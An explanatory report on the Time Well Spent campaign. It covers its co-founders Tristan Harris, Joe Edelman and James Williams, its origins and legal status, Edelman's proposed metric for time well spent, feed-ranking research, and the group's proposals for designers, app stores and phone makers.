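# The Founding of Time Well Spent and Its Co-founders, Tristan Harris, Joe Edelman and James Williams

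## Who founded Time Well Spent, and when?

Time Well Spent was a small American advocacy group of the mid-2010s that wanted technology companies to change how they design products and judge success. It argued that an app succeeds when people value the time they spend on it, and that the number of minutes they spend is a poor measure of this. Tristan Harris, a former Google designer, led the group and did most of its public speaking. Its other co-founders were Joe Edelman, a programmer and social theorist, and James Williams, who had left Google to study philosophy. In 2018 Harris launched the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), a nonprofit in San Francisco, with Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando to continue the campaign.

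### Engagement metrics and the attention economy

The group's main target was engagement metrics, which measure a product's success by what its users do, such as how many minutes they stay, how often they click or comment, and how soon they return. These numbers are easy to collect because the software logs the behaviour anyway, and a team can see them move within days of a change. For example, a company might test two versions of a video page, one of which starts the next video automatically. If people who get that version stay longer, the company keeps it and starts the next test from there, without anyone having to ask whether the viewers were glad they stayed.

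The attention economy is the market in which companies, mostly paid by advertisers, compete for people's time and attention. A business funded by advertising usually earns more when people spend longer on its product, because each extra minute leaves room for another advertisement, and all its rivals want the same waking hours. In *The Binge Breaker*, a profile of Harris for The Atlantic, Bosker (2016) quotes him describing where this competition leads as a "race to the bottom of the brain stem".

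Edelman put the complaint in more economic terms. In *Joe Edelman on the Power of Values*, a Jim Rutt Show podcast interview from after the group's time, he said that maximising time on site does harm that the companies do not bear. Services compete for people's attention, and people later regret many of the hours they lose. His examples were YouTube and Facebook's News Feed. Jim Rutt, the host, contrasted this with The Source, an early consumer online service where he had worked, which charged about ten dollars an hour. Longer sessions brought in more revenue, but the company did not want customers to stay on too long, because someone who received an $800 bill would quit. A free service has less reason to care whether users regret the time they spent, because they will not get a bill that makes them quit.

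Not all companies accepted this description of themselves. A Facebook spokesperson told Bosker that the network tried to maximise the quality of the experience rather than time on the site, and that it surveyed users every day to check. Harris himself said that increasing time spent on Gmail was never an explicit goal while he worked on it. He was bothered that his colleagues were not considering the billions of interruptions they would cause by making phones buzz for each new email.

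### The founders' earlier careers

Harris grew up in the San Francisco Bay Area and studied computer science at Stanford while interning at Apple. He then began a master's degree and joined Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab, run by the experimental psychologist B. J. Fogg. The lab studied persuasive design, which is interface design intended to change what people do. Fogg's course drew on the psychology of conditioning, including clicker training for dogs. An instant "like" after someone posts a photo works similarly by rewarding the act, which can turn an occasional habit into a daily one. According to Bosker, Harris was troubled that only one of the course's ten sessions dealt with the ethics of persuasive design. Fogg replied that ethics was taught throughout the curriculum.

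Harris dropped out of the master's programme and co-founded a start-up, Apture. IAPP's *Tristan Harris*, a short biography on the site of an association of privacy professionals, dates the founding to 2007. Apture put explanatory pop-ups on thousands of websites, including that of The New York Times. Harris wanted the pop-ups to make readers curious, but the publishers wanted readers to stay on their pages longer, and he felt caught between these aims. Google bought the company in 2011, and he ended up on the team building Gmail's Inbox app.

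In 2008 Edelman was working at CouchSurfing, a site that matches travellers with people willing to put them up. He wrote in his résumé that he "invented the metrics and dashboards that drove the organization", developed the algorithm that paired guests with hosts, and managed the engineers during a period of rapid growth. He also listed a prototype of what became Microsoft's Kinect, a community kitchen in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, and more than forty in-person games and theatrical events. After CouchSurfing he ran Citizen Logistics, a start-up of a few people that wrote software for coordinating workforces in real time, and then worked on OpenOutcomes, a public data repository meant to help people waste less time online.

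Edelman's view of the internet changed in the same years. In his talk *Practical Techniques to Align Markets, Recommenders, Social Networks, and Organizations with Meaning*, he says that in 2008 he was a true believer who expected projects such as Wikipedia and CouchSurfing to bring about a better economy. By 2012 he had "sobered up". He thought the News Feed and YouTube had replaced television and added hours of screen time to each person's day. CouchSurfing had tried to maximise the meaningful time its users spent with each other, and he thought other companies could do something similar.

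Williams worked in advertising at Google before he took a doctorate at Oxford. The Center for Humane Technology's *Team and Board* page describes him as a philosopher at the Oxford Internet Institute and "Ex-Google". Two of the three founders had therefore worked for Google, one of the largest sellers of advertising in the world.

### From a slide deck to a public campaign

Accounts usually begin at Google in 2013. Harris's team had spent months refining the look of the Gmail app to make email more "delightful", but he had come to think that this overlooked the larger question of whether email was improving anyone's life. Some months after a trip to the Burning Man festival, he wrote a slide presentation called "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention", which was 144 pages long by Bosker's count. In it, he argued that a handful of designers at Google, Apple and Facebook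 had unprecedented influence over how millions of people spend their attention. He sent it to ten colleagues, and it spread to more than 5,000 Google employees, including Larry Page, then chief executive, who discussed it with Harris a year later.

The deck led to a new job for Harris as "product philosopher", in which he researched how Google could adopt ethical design, but it seems to have achieved little else. Chris Messina, then a designer at Google, remembered a lot of nodding, "and then people go back to work". Harris blamed inertia. Teams had product road maps to follow, and they put fixing obvious problems ahead of rethinking a whole service.

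In the Center for Humane Technology's *Impact and Story*, Harris is already a design ethicist (the other title that sources give for his role) when he notices the problem and writes the deck. Bosker's order, in which the deck comes first, is more likely. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *How do you ethically steer the thoughts and actions* says he was an ethicist for three years before leaving in 2016, so he would have started the job at about the time of the deck or just after it.

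In December 2014 Harris introduced the phrase "time well spent" to the public in a TEDxBrussels talk about technology that helps people spend their time well. By April 2015 the campaign had its name and was under way. The notes to Digital Mindfulness' *Meaningful Digital Experiences With Tristan Harris* (2015), a podcast episode from that month, describe him as working on behaviour and ethics for Google and also on "an independent design movement for Time Well Spent". The page was edited in October 2016, but this wording probably predates the edit, because Harris was no longer at Google by then.

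Sources disagree by a year about when Harris left. Bosker, in The Atlantic's November 2016 issue, wrote that he left "last December", meaning December 2015. Newton's 2018 article for The Verge, *'Time well spent' is shaping up to be tech's next big debate*, gives 2016, as do the Institute for New Economic Thinking and a TEDxSanFrancisco speaker biography. Bosker's date is the most specific and was published closest to the event. The dates may be only a few weeks apart, if Harris left at the end of 2015 and began campaigning full-time at the start of 2016.

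In 2016 the campaign reached mostly people in the industry. Harris spoke at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, the O'Reilly Design Conference and an internal meeting of Facebook designers, and a video of one of his TEDx talks passed a million views. The campaign reached the wider public in 2017. PBS NewsHour interviewed him in January in a joint project with The Atlantic, and CBS's 60 Minutes followed in April. In a WIRED interview that survives as VRrOOm's *Don't Let Social Media And VR Highjack Your Mind*, Harris later traced the idea's spread to the 60 Minutes broadcast, which he said led to an appearance on Sam Harris's podcast that "went viral through Silicon Valley". He also spoke at the main TED conference that year. In October the Guardian published Lewis (2017), *'Our minds can be hijacked'*, a long feature on technology workers who were cutting themselves off from the products they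 had helped to build.

By January 2018, the phrase "time well spent" had spread enough that Mark Zuckerberg used it about Facebook. The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) launched the same year. Its biography page, *Tristan Harris*, goes directly from the 2013 deck to the television and TED appearances of 2017, omitting the Brussels talk and all of 2016, when Time Well Spent was doing its early work under its own name.

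### Who did what

In late 2016, Bosker wrote, Time Well Spent was "more a label for [Harris's] crusade" than a full organisation, with Harris as its only employee, paying for it himself and drawing on a network of volunteers. Max Stossel, a poet and filmmaker who performed in an early campaign video, *This Panda Is Dancing*, described it as "just a group of people around a movement" in a February 2017 interview, the Garrison Institute's *Aligning Technology with Humanity*.

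Bosker credits Edelman with "much of the research informing Time Well Spent's vision" and describes him as co-director of a think tank that argued for more respectful software. By her account, he and Harris had spent five years trading ideas and leading workshops together, so they were working together by about 2011, before the deck. They were also "coordinating loosely" on a code of conduct for designers.

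CHT's team page gives both Edelman and Williams the title "Co-Founder, Time Well Spent". Bosker describes what Edelman contributed, but Williams's contribution is much harder to determine. The title shows that Harris's organisation regards Williams as a founder, but not which ideas were his or when he joined. "Co-founder" also doesn't imply a job here, since Harris was the only one paid, if anyone was.

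### Who coined the name

At least four versions are in circulation.

- In January 2018 Newton reported Edelman as saying that he had coined the term with Harris five years earlier, which would be about 2013.
- On The Jim Rutt Show, Edelman said that he coined it himself, and connected it to 2016, when he gave a talk called "Is Anything Worth Maximizing?"
- RadicalxChange's *Joe Edelman*, a short biography, also credits him alone, and says that he coined the term for "a family of metrics" which teams at Facebook, Google and Apple adopted.
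- Other accounts treat the concept as a joint creation of Harris, Edelman and Williams, which Harris then presented in Brussels.

Harris was using the phrase in public in 2014, so it cannot date from 2016. But Edelman was talking to Rutt about a metric that a company could calculate from surveys and use instead of time spent, and his 2016 talk explained how to calculate it. If the slogan dates from around 2013 and the metric from 2016, both of Edelman's statements and the RadicalxChange biography can be true.

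The evidence for who deserves credit is weaker. The 2013 date rests on Edelman's own recollection. "Time well spent" was an ordinary English expression long before any of them used it, so coining it can only mean having the idea to use it as a slogan or a metric. Harris and Edelman had been talking and running workshops together for a couple of years by 2013, and they may not know which of them said it first. The most defensible reading is that the two of them came up with the slogan, possibly with Williams, and that Edelman came up with the metric.

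### Was it a nonprofit?

Some biographies of Harris say that he left Google in December 2015 to co-found Time Well Spent as a 501(c)(3), a tax-exempt charity under US law. Many other sources describe it as a nonprofit without giving its legal status. Newton calls it "a new nonprofit", and the Institute for New Economic Thinking calls it a "non-profit initiative". Stanford's page for Harris's *Making Technology Less Manipulative* (2017), a talk to students, calls it "a nonprofit movement". Idealist's *Time Well Spent*, an undated entry in a directory of charities and volunteer groups, lists it under "Nonprofit" at an address in Oakland, though the group's own text in the entry also calls it a movement.

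Time Well Spent was certainly a nonprofit in the everyday sense of a group that is not out to make money. To be one legally, it had to be a registered body with a ruling from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. Neither Bosker's account of a one-man, self-funded label in 2016 nor Stossel's account of a group of people in early 2017 sounds like a description of such a body.

The easily found tax records all belong to CHT. ProPublica's *Center For Humane Technology* page draws on CHT's annual filings. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, lists 2017 as the year CHT was formed, and Granted AI's *Center For Humane Technology* entry dates its tax-exempt ruling to 2018. Web searches turn up no filing under the name Time Well Spent. A search of state and federal registries might still find one, but on present evidence there was no separate legal charity before CHT, and the claim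 about 2015 probably applies a later status to the early days.

CHT launched publicly in 2018, and as late as mid-January of that year Newton was still calling Harris's nonprofit Time Well Spent. Given the 2017 date, the legal body we know as CHT quite possibly spent its first months under the older name. Its articles of incorporation would show whether it did.

CHT has also counted the earlier campaign as its own work. Its programme statement for fiscal 2018, in Impala's *Center for Humane Technology* profile, lists 60 Minutes among the media through which it had reached millions of people. 60 Minutes broadcast its interview with Harris about three months before that fiscal year began in July 2017.

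This overlap explains why sources disagree about whether Edelman co-founded CHT. Clearer Thinking's *Aligning society with our deepest values and sources of meaning* (2024) and RadicalxChange both introduce him as a co-founder, but CHT names only Harris, Raskin and Fernando. According to Edelman's biography on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, he co-founded CHT, "which was then called" Time Well Spent. He treats the two as one organisation that changed its name, while CHT counts its founders from 2018. By Edelman's reckoning, Williams would also be a co-founder of CHT, but CHT's page lists both Edelman and Williams under "Founding Allies, Key Advisors & Community".

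## How did Edelman propose to measure time well spent?

Edelman first worked on the problem at CouchSurfing, where he designed the metrics. In his TEDxBrussels talk, *How better tech could protect us from distraction*, Harris presented the site as proof that a company could measure something better than time spent. CouchSurfing aimed to create lasting, positive experiences between people who had never met, rather than just match guests with hosts. Harris said it introduced a way to measure those experiences in 2007.

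For each pair who met, the company estimated the hours they had spent together from the number of days. It then asked both people how positive the experience had been. It took the positive hours and subtracted the time people had spent on the website, which Harris called a cost to their lives. The company called the remainder "net orchestrated conviviality".

As an invented example, suppose a guest and a host spend 30 hours together and rate the time as 80% good, which makes 24 good hours. If they spent 5 hours on the website searching and exchanging messages, subtracting those hours gives the visit a score of 19. A better search page that cut the 5 hours to 2 would raise the score to 22, but a company that maximised time on site would count the same change as a loss.

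Harris did not explain how the ratings became positive hours. One way is to multiply by a percentage. Another is to count the whole visit whenever both people enjoyed it, which would give 25 in this example. He also said these hours would never have existed without CouchSurfing, which overstates the site's effect. A guest who found no host would probably have gone to a hostel and might have enjoyed the company there, so the site should be credited only with the difference.

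The talk does not name the designer of this measure, but it was probably Edelman, whose RadicalxChange biography calls his CouchSurfing metrics "meaning-based".

Harris wanted other companies to copy the calculation. A professional network could count the job offers that people were excited to get, minus the time they spent on the site. This works when people benefit away from the screen. On YouTube or Facebook's News Feed, most of the benefit comes from watching and reading, so subtracting all that time would give even a very good video site a terrible score. A measure for these products has to distinguish which minutes on the site were well spent.

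Edelman's next tools seem to have headed in this direction. OpenOutcomes, his public data repository, had a companion Chrome extension called NoRegrets, and its code collection included a program called Hindsight. The names suggest he was already interested in what people later thought of how they had spent their time. Edelman's résumé does not explain how these tools worked, what data they gathered or whether anyone used them.

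### Asking people about yesterday

Edelman explained the time-well-spent metric on The Jim Rutt Show. In an interview or survey, people report what they did yesterday and how long they spent on each activity. They are then asked whether each activity was a better use of the time than everything else they could have been doing. An interviewer may help them think of alternatives. The time counts towards the total only if the answer is an emphatic yes.

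Someone might spend 90 minutes on YouTube, 40 of them learning to fix a bicycle and 50 watching clips that autoplayed. If she is delighted about the bicycle but would rather have phoned her sister than watched the clips, Edelman's metric records only 40 minutes, while an engagement metric records all 90.

The comparison with alternatives makes this stricter than a satisfaction survey. She might have given the clips four stars out of five, but they still fail if the phone call would have been better. Taken literally, the question would let hardly anything pass, because there is almost always something better to do. In practice, people will compare an activity with the two or three alternatives that come to mind.

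A company also has to turn the answers into a score, and the formula it chooses can change which product scores higher. The following example is this report's, not Edelman's. People use app A for 120 minutes a day and consider 30% of that time well spent. They use app B for 30 minutes a day and consider 90% of that time well spent.

| | App A | App B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-spent minutes | 36 | 27 | A |
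| Share of time well spent | 30% | 90% | B |
| Well-spent minutes minus other minutes | −48 | +24 | B |

The first row shows the total Edelman described on the podcast. I am wary of it because it leaves out the other 84 minutes people spend on app A.

If its owner adds a feature that keeps people for another hour, of which they value six minutes, the total time well spent rises from 36 minutes to 42. The change looks like a success, even though poorly spent time has grown from 84 minutes to 138.

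The share has the opposite weakness, because an app that people open for one minute a day to check a bus time could score 100% and beat a language course that gives them half an hour they value. Subtracting the other minutes comes closest to the CouchSurfing sum, and it penalises app A for wasting people's time. But it assumes, for no obvious reason, that a poorly spent minute does as much harm as a well-spent minute does good. A company would do best to look at all three numbers and be suspicious of any change that improves only the total.

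### Memory and missed alternatives

Every version of the metric relies on people's memories, but few people can say how often they looked at their phones yesterday, let alone for how long. The company can fairly easily fix this part of the problem by taking the minutes from its logs, so that people only have to judge whether the time was well spent.

Whether time was well spent is harder to pin down because people's judgement of it changes. Someone who stays up until two playing a game with friends may love it that night, regret it at work the next morning and remember it fondly a year later. In *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018) asked which of these reactions reveals what a person really wants, and found no settled answer. Asking the next day is a reasonable compromise, since people still remember the details and the temptation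 has passed, but it tends to favour activities that leave people fresh in the morning.

Much of their paper is an invented conversation among executives who need a metric for their company. One proposes minimising regret. The company's ethicist objects that people who regret a choice might have regretted the alternative even more, and that people who regret nothing may not realise what they missed. The second objection is the more serious one for Edelman. A lonely person may truthfully say that watching videos was his best option last night. The video site then gets full credit under the metric, even if years of watching videos are part of the reason he is lonely.

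To address this, Edelman had the interviewer help people think of alternatives. This helps, but it also lets the interviewer influence the result. For example, an evening of videos looks worse compared with dinner with a friend than with doing laundry. If the interviewer uses the same prompts for every product, comparisons between products may still be useful even when the number of minutes is unreliable. Lyngs and colleagues similarly thought that no metric was clearly the best, but that clicks and time spent were clearly among the worse ones.

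### Values, norms and ideological commitments

Edelman later told Rutt that his 2016 talk had overlooked how hard it is for many people to judge whether their time was well spent. They have to compare the life they are living with the one they would find most meaningful, and they may be wrong about what that life is.

His explanation depends on distinguishing three things that people usually lump together as "values". He uses the word only for ways of acting that a person finds meaningful in themselves, such as being honest with a friend or inventing something with a colleague. A norm is an expectation that people feel they have to meet, and an ideological commitment is an expectation that they want others to meet. For example, an office with a daily stand-up meeting will develop a norm of getting to the point, because one rambling speaker wastes everyone's time. An employee who hurries through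 her update is following the norm, and one who tells others to hurry up has an ideological commitment to it, but brevity is a value for either of them only if they find it meaningful in itself.

The same behaviour can come from any of these motives. In *Joe Edelman on Designing Meaningful Things*, an interview with the podcaster David Wright (2022), Edelman gave the example of a parent being honest with a child. The parent may want to establish that this family tells the truth, which is an ideological commitment, or may find the honesty meaningful in that moment, which is a value. Edelman thought most parents could say afterwards which it had been.

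Internalised norms are expectations people have absorbed and mistake for their values. Edelman gave Rutt the example of someone who believes he should always be dieting, doing push-ups and working on a side business, when that life would make him miserable. Such a person might wrongly tell a survey that a happy evening of films was a waste because it was unproductive, or praise an app that kept him working until midnight. A company that maximised his survey ratings would give him more of the life that exhausts him.

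Edelman's remedy was a longer interview. The easiest way to start, he told Wright, is to ask for a story about a meaningful experience. The interviewer then asks what made it meaningful and writes the answer on a short "values card". A survey based on the card can go to tens of thousands of people to find out whether the same thing is happening for them. The company then measures whether people got to live by a particular value during an hour, instead of whether the hour beat its alternatives, which was the 2016 question.

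Wright had tried the method on his parents-in-law. They understood at once what he meant by a meaningful experience and had an energetic conversation about things that mattered to them, but the distinction between values and ideologies remained unclear. Edelman replied that his students also need a lot of practice before they can tell the two apart. Needing that much practice is a drawback, because companies would have to use the method on a large scale.

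Wright also asked why anyone should trust what people say over what they do, since behaviour is a fact and people can easily make up motives afterwards. Edelman replied that behaviour fits too many explanations. An economist who looks only at behaviour has to conclude that a smoker who keeps failing to quit prefers to smoke, and can learn that he wants to stop only by listening to him.

This is a good argument for asking people, but it leaves open when an interviewer should disbelieve them. The original survey let users judge their own time. If an interviewer can dismiss an answer as an internalised norm, the interviewer's own ideas about a good life can influence which answers count. Edelman's best protection against this is that the person interviewed makes the final decision about which motive was theirs.

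Some evidence suggests that interviews get better answers than forms. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe a social media feed they would like. Half then answered an AI interviewer's questions about what the feed was for, which topics it should cover and what kinds of posts they wanted. The other half got written instructions covering similar ground and described their feed again. A program built feeds from the descriptions, using real posts from the social network Bluesky.

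Of those who had the interview, 48% preferred the resulting feed to the one from their first description, 29% preferred the first and 23% had no preference. Written instructions made almost no difference, with 33% preferring the new feed and 28% the old. Some people disliked the interview feeds because they were narrow and repetitive. People who had the interview also rated posts lower in general, including posts from their original feed, perhaps because it had made them pickier. So an interview can change people's standards as well as reveal them. The interviewer did not try to separate values from norms, so the study did not test the most distinctive part of Edelman's method.

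### Ranking by what people say they want

Edelman's metric would matter most if companies used it to decide what to show people. The closest research is on feeds that rank posts by what users say they want instead of by engagement.

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) describes an early attempt at Twitter to infer what users valued without a survey. The researchers treated value as a hidden yes-or-no variable and estimated its probability from what users did with a notification. To do this, they had to assume what one action meant, and they assumed that nobody clicks "See less often" on something they value. From three days of data on millions of users, their model estimated a 65% chance that a user valued a notification they had clicked on, and 93% for one they had replied to.

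These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions. An earlier version did not account for people often opening a notification before deciding they want fewer like it, and it treated most actions as signs that users did not value what they saw. Even the final version put the chance that a user valued a tweet at 95% if they lingered on it for more than 12 seconds, which is close to the assumption that Time Well Spent attacked. The researchers did not test whether users were happier with the result.

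For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that the engagement algorithm had picked for each user and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then showed each user both sets mixed together and asked, for each tweet, whether the user wanted to see others like it.

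Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings vary), but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. These results support the group's complaint that time spent is a poor guide to what people value, though they do not show that users disliked the engagement feed as a whole.

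The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference and kept the top ten. The new selection was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed, mostly because the re-ranking removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. People who choose their own feed may therefore choose a more comfortable one that is no fairer to their opponents. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility largely avoided the problem.

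Nobody used the re-ranked feed, and it drew on only twenty tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. A real feed could search thousands of posts for polite ones from the other side. The question also differed from Edelman's, since a person can want more tweets like this one and still wish they had spent the evening doing something else.

A more recent study compared feeds with people's broader principles. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal security, and measured which of these appeared in the posts the algorithm promoted. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their stated values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The algorithm's selection from those posts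 tended to go against those values, with a correlation of −0.15.

Replies may be part of the reason. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but their replies matched those values much less closely. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so someone who argues with a post may be shown more posts of that kind. The researchers have not yet tested this explanation with an experiment. Edelman would also have doubts, because people who tick "caring" on a questionnaire may be reporting an internalised norm.

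The same doubt applies to *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), in which 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 put together an ideal news feed for a fictional person. They favoured accuracy and diversity, and rated their feeds as more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement. Their interest in diversity is encouraging after the one-sided feeds in the Twitter study. But they were choosing for someone else, and what people think others should read is closer to an ideological commitment than to a value in Edelman's sense.

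## What did the group ask designers and app stores to change?

A company could use Edelman's metric to learn that its users regretted how they had spent their evenings, but someone would still have to change the product. Time Well Spent asked designers to stop using techniques that exploit weaknesses in how people think. It also wanted ratings and labels that would lead customers to better apps, and it wanted phone makers to limit what apps can do to their users. Harris supplied the catalogue of techniques behind these demands, and Williams developed the fullest theory of what people lose to them.

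### How apps hold attention

In his 2017 talk at Stanford, Harris traced his interest in persuasion to the magic he practised as a child. A magician exploits limits of attention that the audience does not notice, and an ordinary question can do the same. If a speaker asks half a room whether Africa has more or fewer than 50 countries and the other half whether it has more or fewer than 150, the two halves will give different estimates, and everyone will feel that the guess was their own.

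His May 2016 essay, "How Technology Hijacks People's Minds", applied this idea to apps. Fortune (2016) described it as a criticism of nearly every consumer internet product, including Facebook, LinkedIn, Gmail and Netflix. The essay describes ten techniques, four of which are enough to show its argument.

One issue is control of the menu. A menu gives people the illusion that they are seeing all the available options, according to getAbstract's summary of *How Technology Hijacks People's Minds*. Someone with a free evening who picks up a phone sees messages, videos and other people's photographs, but not the option of calling on a neighbour, which might be a better idea. At Stanford, Harris said that home screens and notifications should consult "the most reflective part of ourselves". A phone built this way might first show what its owner had planned for the evening and keep the videos a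 few taps away.

Slot machines keep people playing because the reward is unpredictable, and checking for new posts or email works in much the same way. Most checks turn up nothing of interest, but people check again because the next one might bring good news. A designer can remove the gamble and still deliver the messages, for example in batches at times the user has picked.

Interruptions are more direct. Harris told the students that an email arriving while someone is working pushes thoughts into their mind without their choosing it. In *Stand Out of Our Light*, Williams (2018) reports that Android phones alone send more than 11 billion notifications a day to over a billion users, and that someone who was concentrating needs 23 minutes on average to regain focus. Multiplying these figures would overstate the time lost, because many notifications arrive when the user isn't concentrating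 on anything. The obvious remedy is for the phone to hold back whatever isn't urgent.

Endless feeds remove the point at which people would normally stop, such as the last page of a newspaper. Autoplay also starts the next video before the viewer has decided to watch it. Harris called this a "bottomless bowl". He preferred voice assistants, earphones and watches, which let people do one thing without giving them an infinite list to explore. Those devices suit setting a timer or answering a message, but not looking through friends' photographs. A feed that ends when people have seen everything new would be more useful for that.

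### What Williams thought people lose

Williams published his book in the year the group gave way to CHT, so it shows his thinking at the end of the campaign rather than at the start. He begins by noting that people want to learn the piano or spend more time with their families, while the dashboards in design meetings track time on site and clicks. He compares this mismatch to a car's GPS that takes its owner to the wrong street, then the wrong side of town, then another city. Any driver would return it, yet people put up with the same thing from their phones.

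Williams writes that nobody wakes up wondering how much time they can spend on social media that day. That is true, and it shows that a company's target differs from its users' goals, but it doesn't show which hours those users wasted. Nobody sets out to spend as long as possible in the pub with friends either, and they may still be glad of a long evening there.

Williams then distinguishes three layers of attention, which he names after kinds of light. The "spotlight" is attention to the task at hand. A notification can disrupt it, as when a person gets up to put the kettle on, sees an alert from the game Candy Crush, and doesn't make the tea.

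The "starlight" is attention to the longer-term goals and values that guide people. Williams had wanted to communicate with people he cared about, but he lost sight of that goal when he began writing clever posts to collect likes. He found that he was playing to win a game without knowing what winning would look like.

The "daylight" is the set of capacities, such as reflection, memory and reasoning, that let people define their goals and values. Phones can weaken these capacities by filling the small gaps in a day when people might otherwise have thought about their priorities. Williams considers this the most serious loss, because people who have drifted from their goals can still notice and return to them unless they can no longer work out what those goals are. People who have lost that ability would also be poor judges of whether yesterday's time was well spent, which is a problem for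 Edelman's survey.

Williams has less evidence for his larger claims. Most people have been distracted from a task by a notification, and experiments on interruption support the point. For his claims about the starlight, Williams relies on his own experience and on looser connections, such as a study which found that fame had become the main value in children's television. The newest programmes in that study date from 2007, before Instagram existed, so Instagram follower counts cannot explain the result. For the daylight, he cites a Hewlett-Packard study in which distractions lowered office workers' IQ scores by 10 points, and University of Texas research in which the mere presence of a phone reduced people's working memory. Both studies measured how people perform with a distraction nearby, so they don't show a permanent loss of capacity.

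### An oath for designers

Harris wanted software designers to take a "Hippocratic oath" that, according to *The Binge Breaker*, would curb the practice of "exposing people's psychological vulnerabilities" and restore users' agency. He also called for new ratings, design standards and certification. To help designers who accepted the argument act on it, the group planned guidelines and an online course to accompany these measures, and ran workshops in what it called "Empowering Design".

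Doctors answer to licensing boards that can end their careers, but anyone can design an app. A designer who refuses to add autoplay may lose the job to someone who will.

Harris's own start-up suggests another weakness in the oath. He told the Stanford students that he had recruited a team of twelve to Apture by promising to help people learn, and that they called the product "lighter fluid for sparks of curiosity". He did not admit to himself that the publishers were paying for longer visits until he and some friends who also ran start-ups formed Doubt Club, a confidential group where they could say what they would never tell investors. The younger Harris would probably have sworn the oath sincerely, but he needed a place to express his doubts and a customer who wanted something other than longer visits.

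### Why would a company funded by advertising comply?

A student at the same talk asked how anyone could persuade Snapchat to drop streaks, which count the consecutive days two friends have sent each other pictures. Harris answered that nobody could, because a company that earns its money from attention will not give up a feature that attracts it, just as YouTube will not stop suggesting the next video. Harris (2017) also used streaks as an example in *How a handful of tech companies control billions of minds every day*, his talk at the main TED conference. The companies' defence, as getAbstract summarises it in its review of Bosker's profile, was that they thought these designs were good business and believed their users were happy.

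Harris therefore wanted to "go up a level" to the companies that make the devices, and he named Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Samsung. They control the choice architecture, which is how a phone presents options and lets apps reach its owner. At the time, he said, Apple and Google gave every app open access to users. A phone maker could limit that access for all apps at once, so no developer would be at a disadvantage for treating users better. He also mentioned going through governments but did not develop the idea.

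This is the strongest part of the group's plan, because it doesn't require a company to reduce its own income. That is truer of some phone makers than others, though. Google makes Android but also sells advertising on YouTube. Apple sells phones but also takes a commission on purchases inside games, including the ones people find hardest to put down.

The group also wanted to build a market for better products, modeled on organic food. A label would tell shoppers which apps respected their time, and enough people would choose those apps that other companies would make similar ones for profit. Time Well Spent's website listed products that people pay for directly, and Harris gave the example of Calendly, which schedules meetings. He accepted that such businesses would grow more slowly than those funded by advertising, much as an economy gives something up when it stops burning coal.

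Charging users helps, but Netflix's example suggests it isn't enough. In 2016 Netflix relied on subscriptions and carried no advertisements, yet it was among the companies in Fortune's account of the essay. Subscribers who watch every night are less likely to cancel, so Netflix still had a reason to encourage more viewing.

Organic food is also easier to choose and to certify than a good app. A shopper can buy organic carrots whatever the neighbours eat, but a better social network is of little use to someone whose friends are all on Facebook. An inspector can check a farm against a list of banned pesticides, but the group had no comparable list for apps and needed another way to tell good ones from bad.

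### Ranking apps by whether people were happy

Time Well Spent tried to learn from users which apps left them happy with their time. Moment, an iPhone app that tracks how long people spend on their phones, asked its users about the apps they had been using. Internet Health Report gives the question as "Are you happy with your time spent?", which they could answer only yes or no. Time Well Spent then published lists of the apps that left people happiest and unhappiest.

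A personal blog post, *If You Want to be Happy, Choose Your Apps Carefully* (2017), describes the results. The meditation app Calm came first, and another meditation app was also in the top three. Google Calendar, a weather app and the navigation app Waze made the top ten. Facebook was among the ten unhappiest. The group also compared how long happy and unhappy users spent on the same app each day:

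| App | Happy users (minutes) | Unhappy users (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 22 | 59 |
| Candy Crush | 12 | 47 |
| Reddit | 29 | 57 |
| Instagram | 26 | 54 |

Across all the apps, unhappy users spent 2.4 times as long as happy ones on average.

The group described a pool of 200,000 iPhone users, and the blog post says the group asked that many people to rate apps, but probably far fewer did. Thrive Global, which got its data from Moment, reported that only about 20,000 of half a million users, or 4%, had submitted ratings. If the same share of the group's pool responded, its lists were based on about 8,000 people. The users had also installed an app to track their own phone use, so many of them probably already worried about it. The group acknowledged this bias on its page.

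The table's two columns describe different people, and nobody tested whether unhappy users became happier after cutting down. It therefore doesn't show that people should limit Facebook to 22 minutes a day. Lonely or bored people may spend longer on Facebook because they are unhappy. The blog post also says that users gave their ratings after seeing how long they had spent on each app. Someone who has just learned that they spent an hour on Instagram may say they are unhappy because an hour sounds like a lot, even if they enjoyed it.

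Another problem with ranking whole apps is that the ratings depend on who keeps using them. People who dislike meditating soon stop opening Calm, so most of those left to rate it like it, whereas people who dislike Facebook may keep opening it because their friends are there. The gap between the two apps is real and reflects badly on Facebook, but it doesn't measure how much good an hour of either would do for the average person. Some users may also have approved of meditation because they thought they should, which is an example of Edelman's problem of internalised norms.

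Moment used a different test for its own weekly list. According to Quartz, an app met the criteria for "time well spent" if happy users spent more time on it than unhappy users did. A good train timetable app would fail this test, because a happy traveller finds the train in twenty seconds while an unhappy one searches for five minutes. For tools like this, the opposite rule follows from the group's own principle.

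### What app makers wrote about themselves

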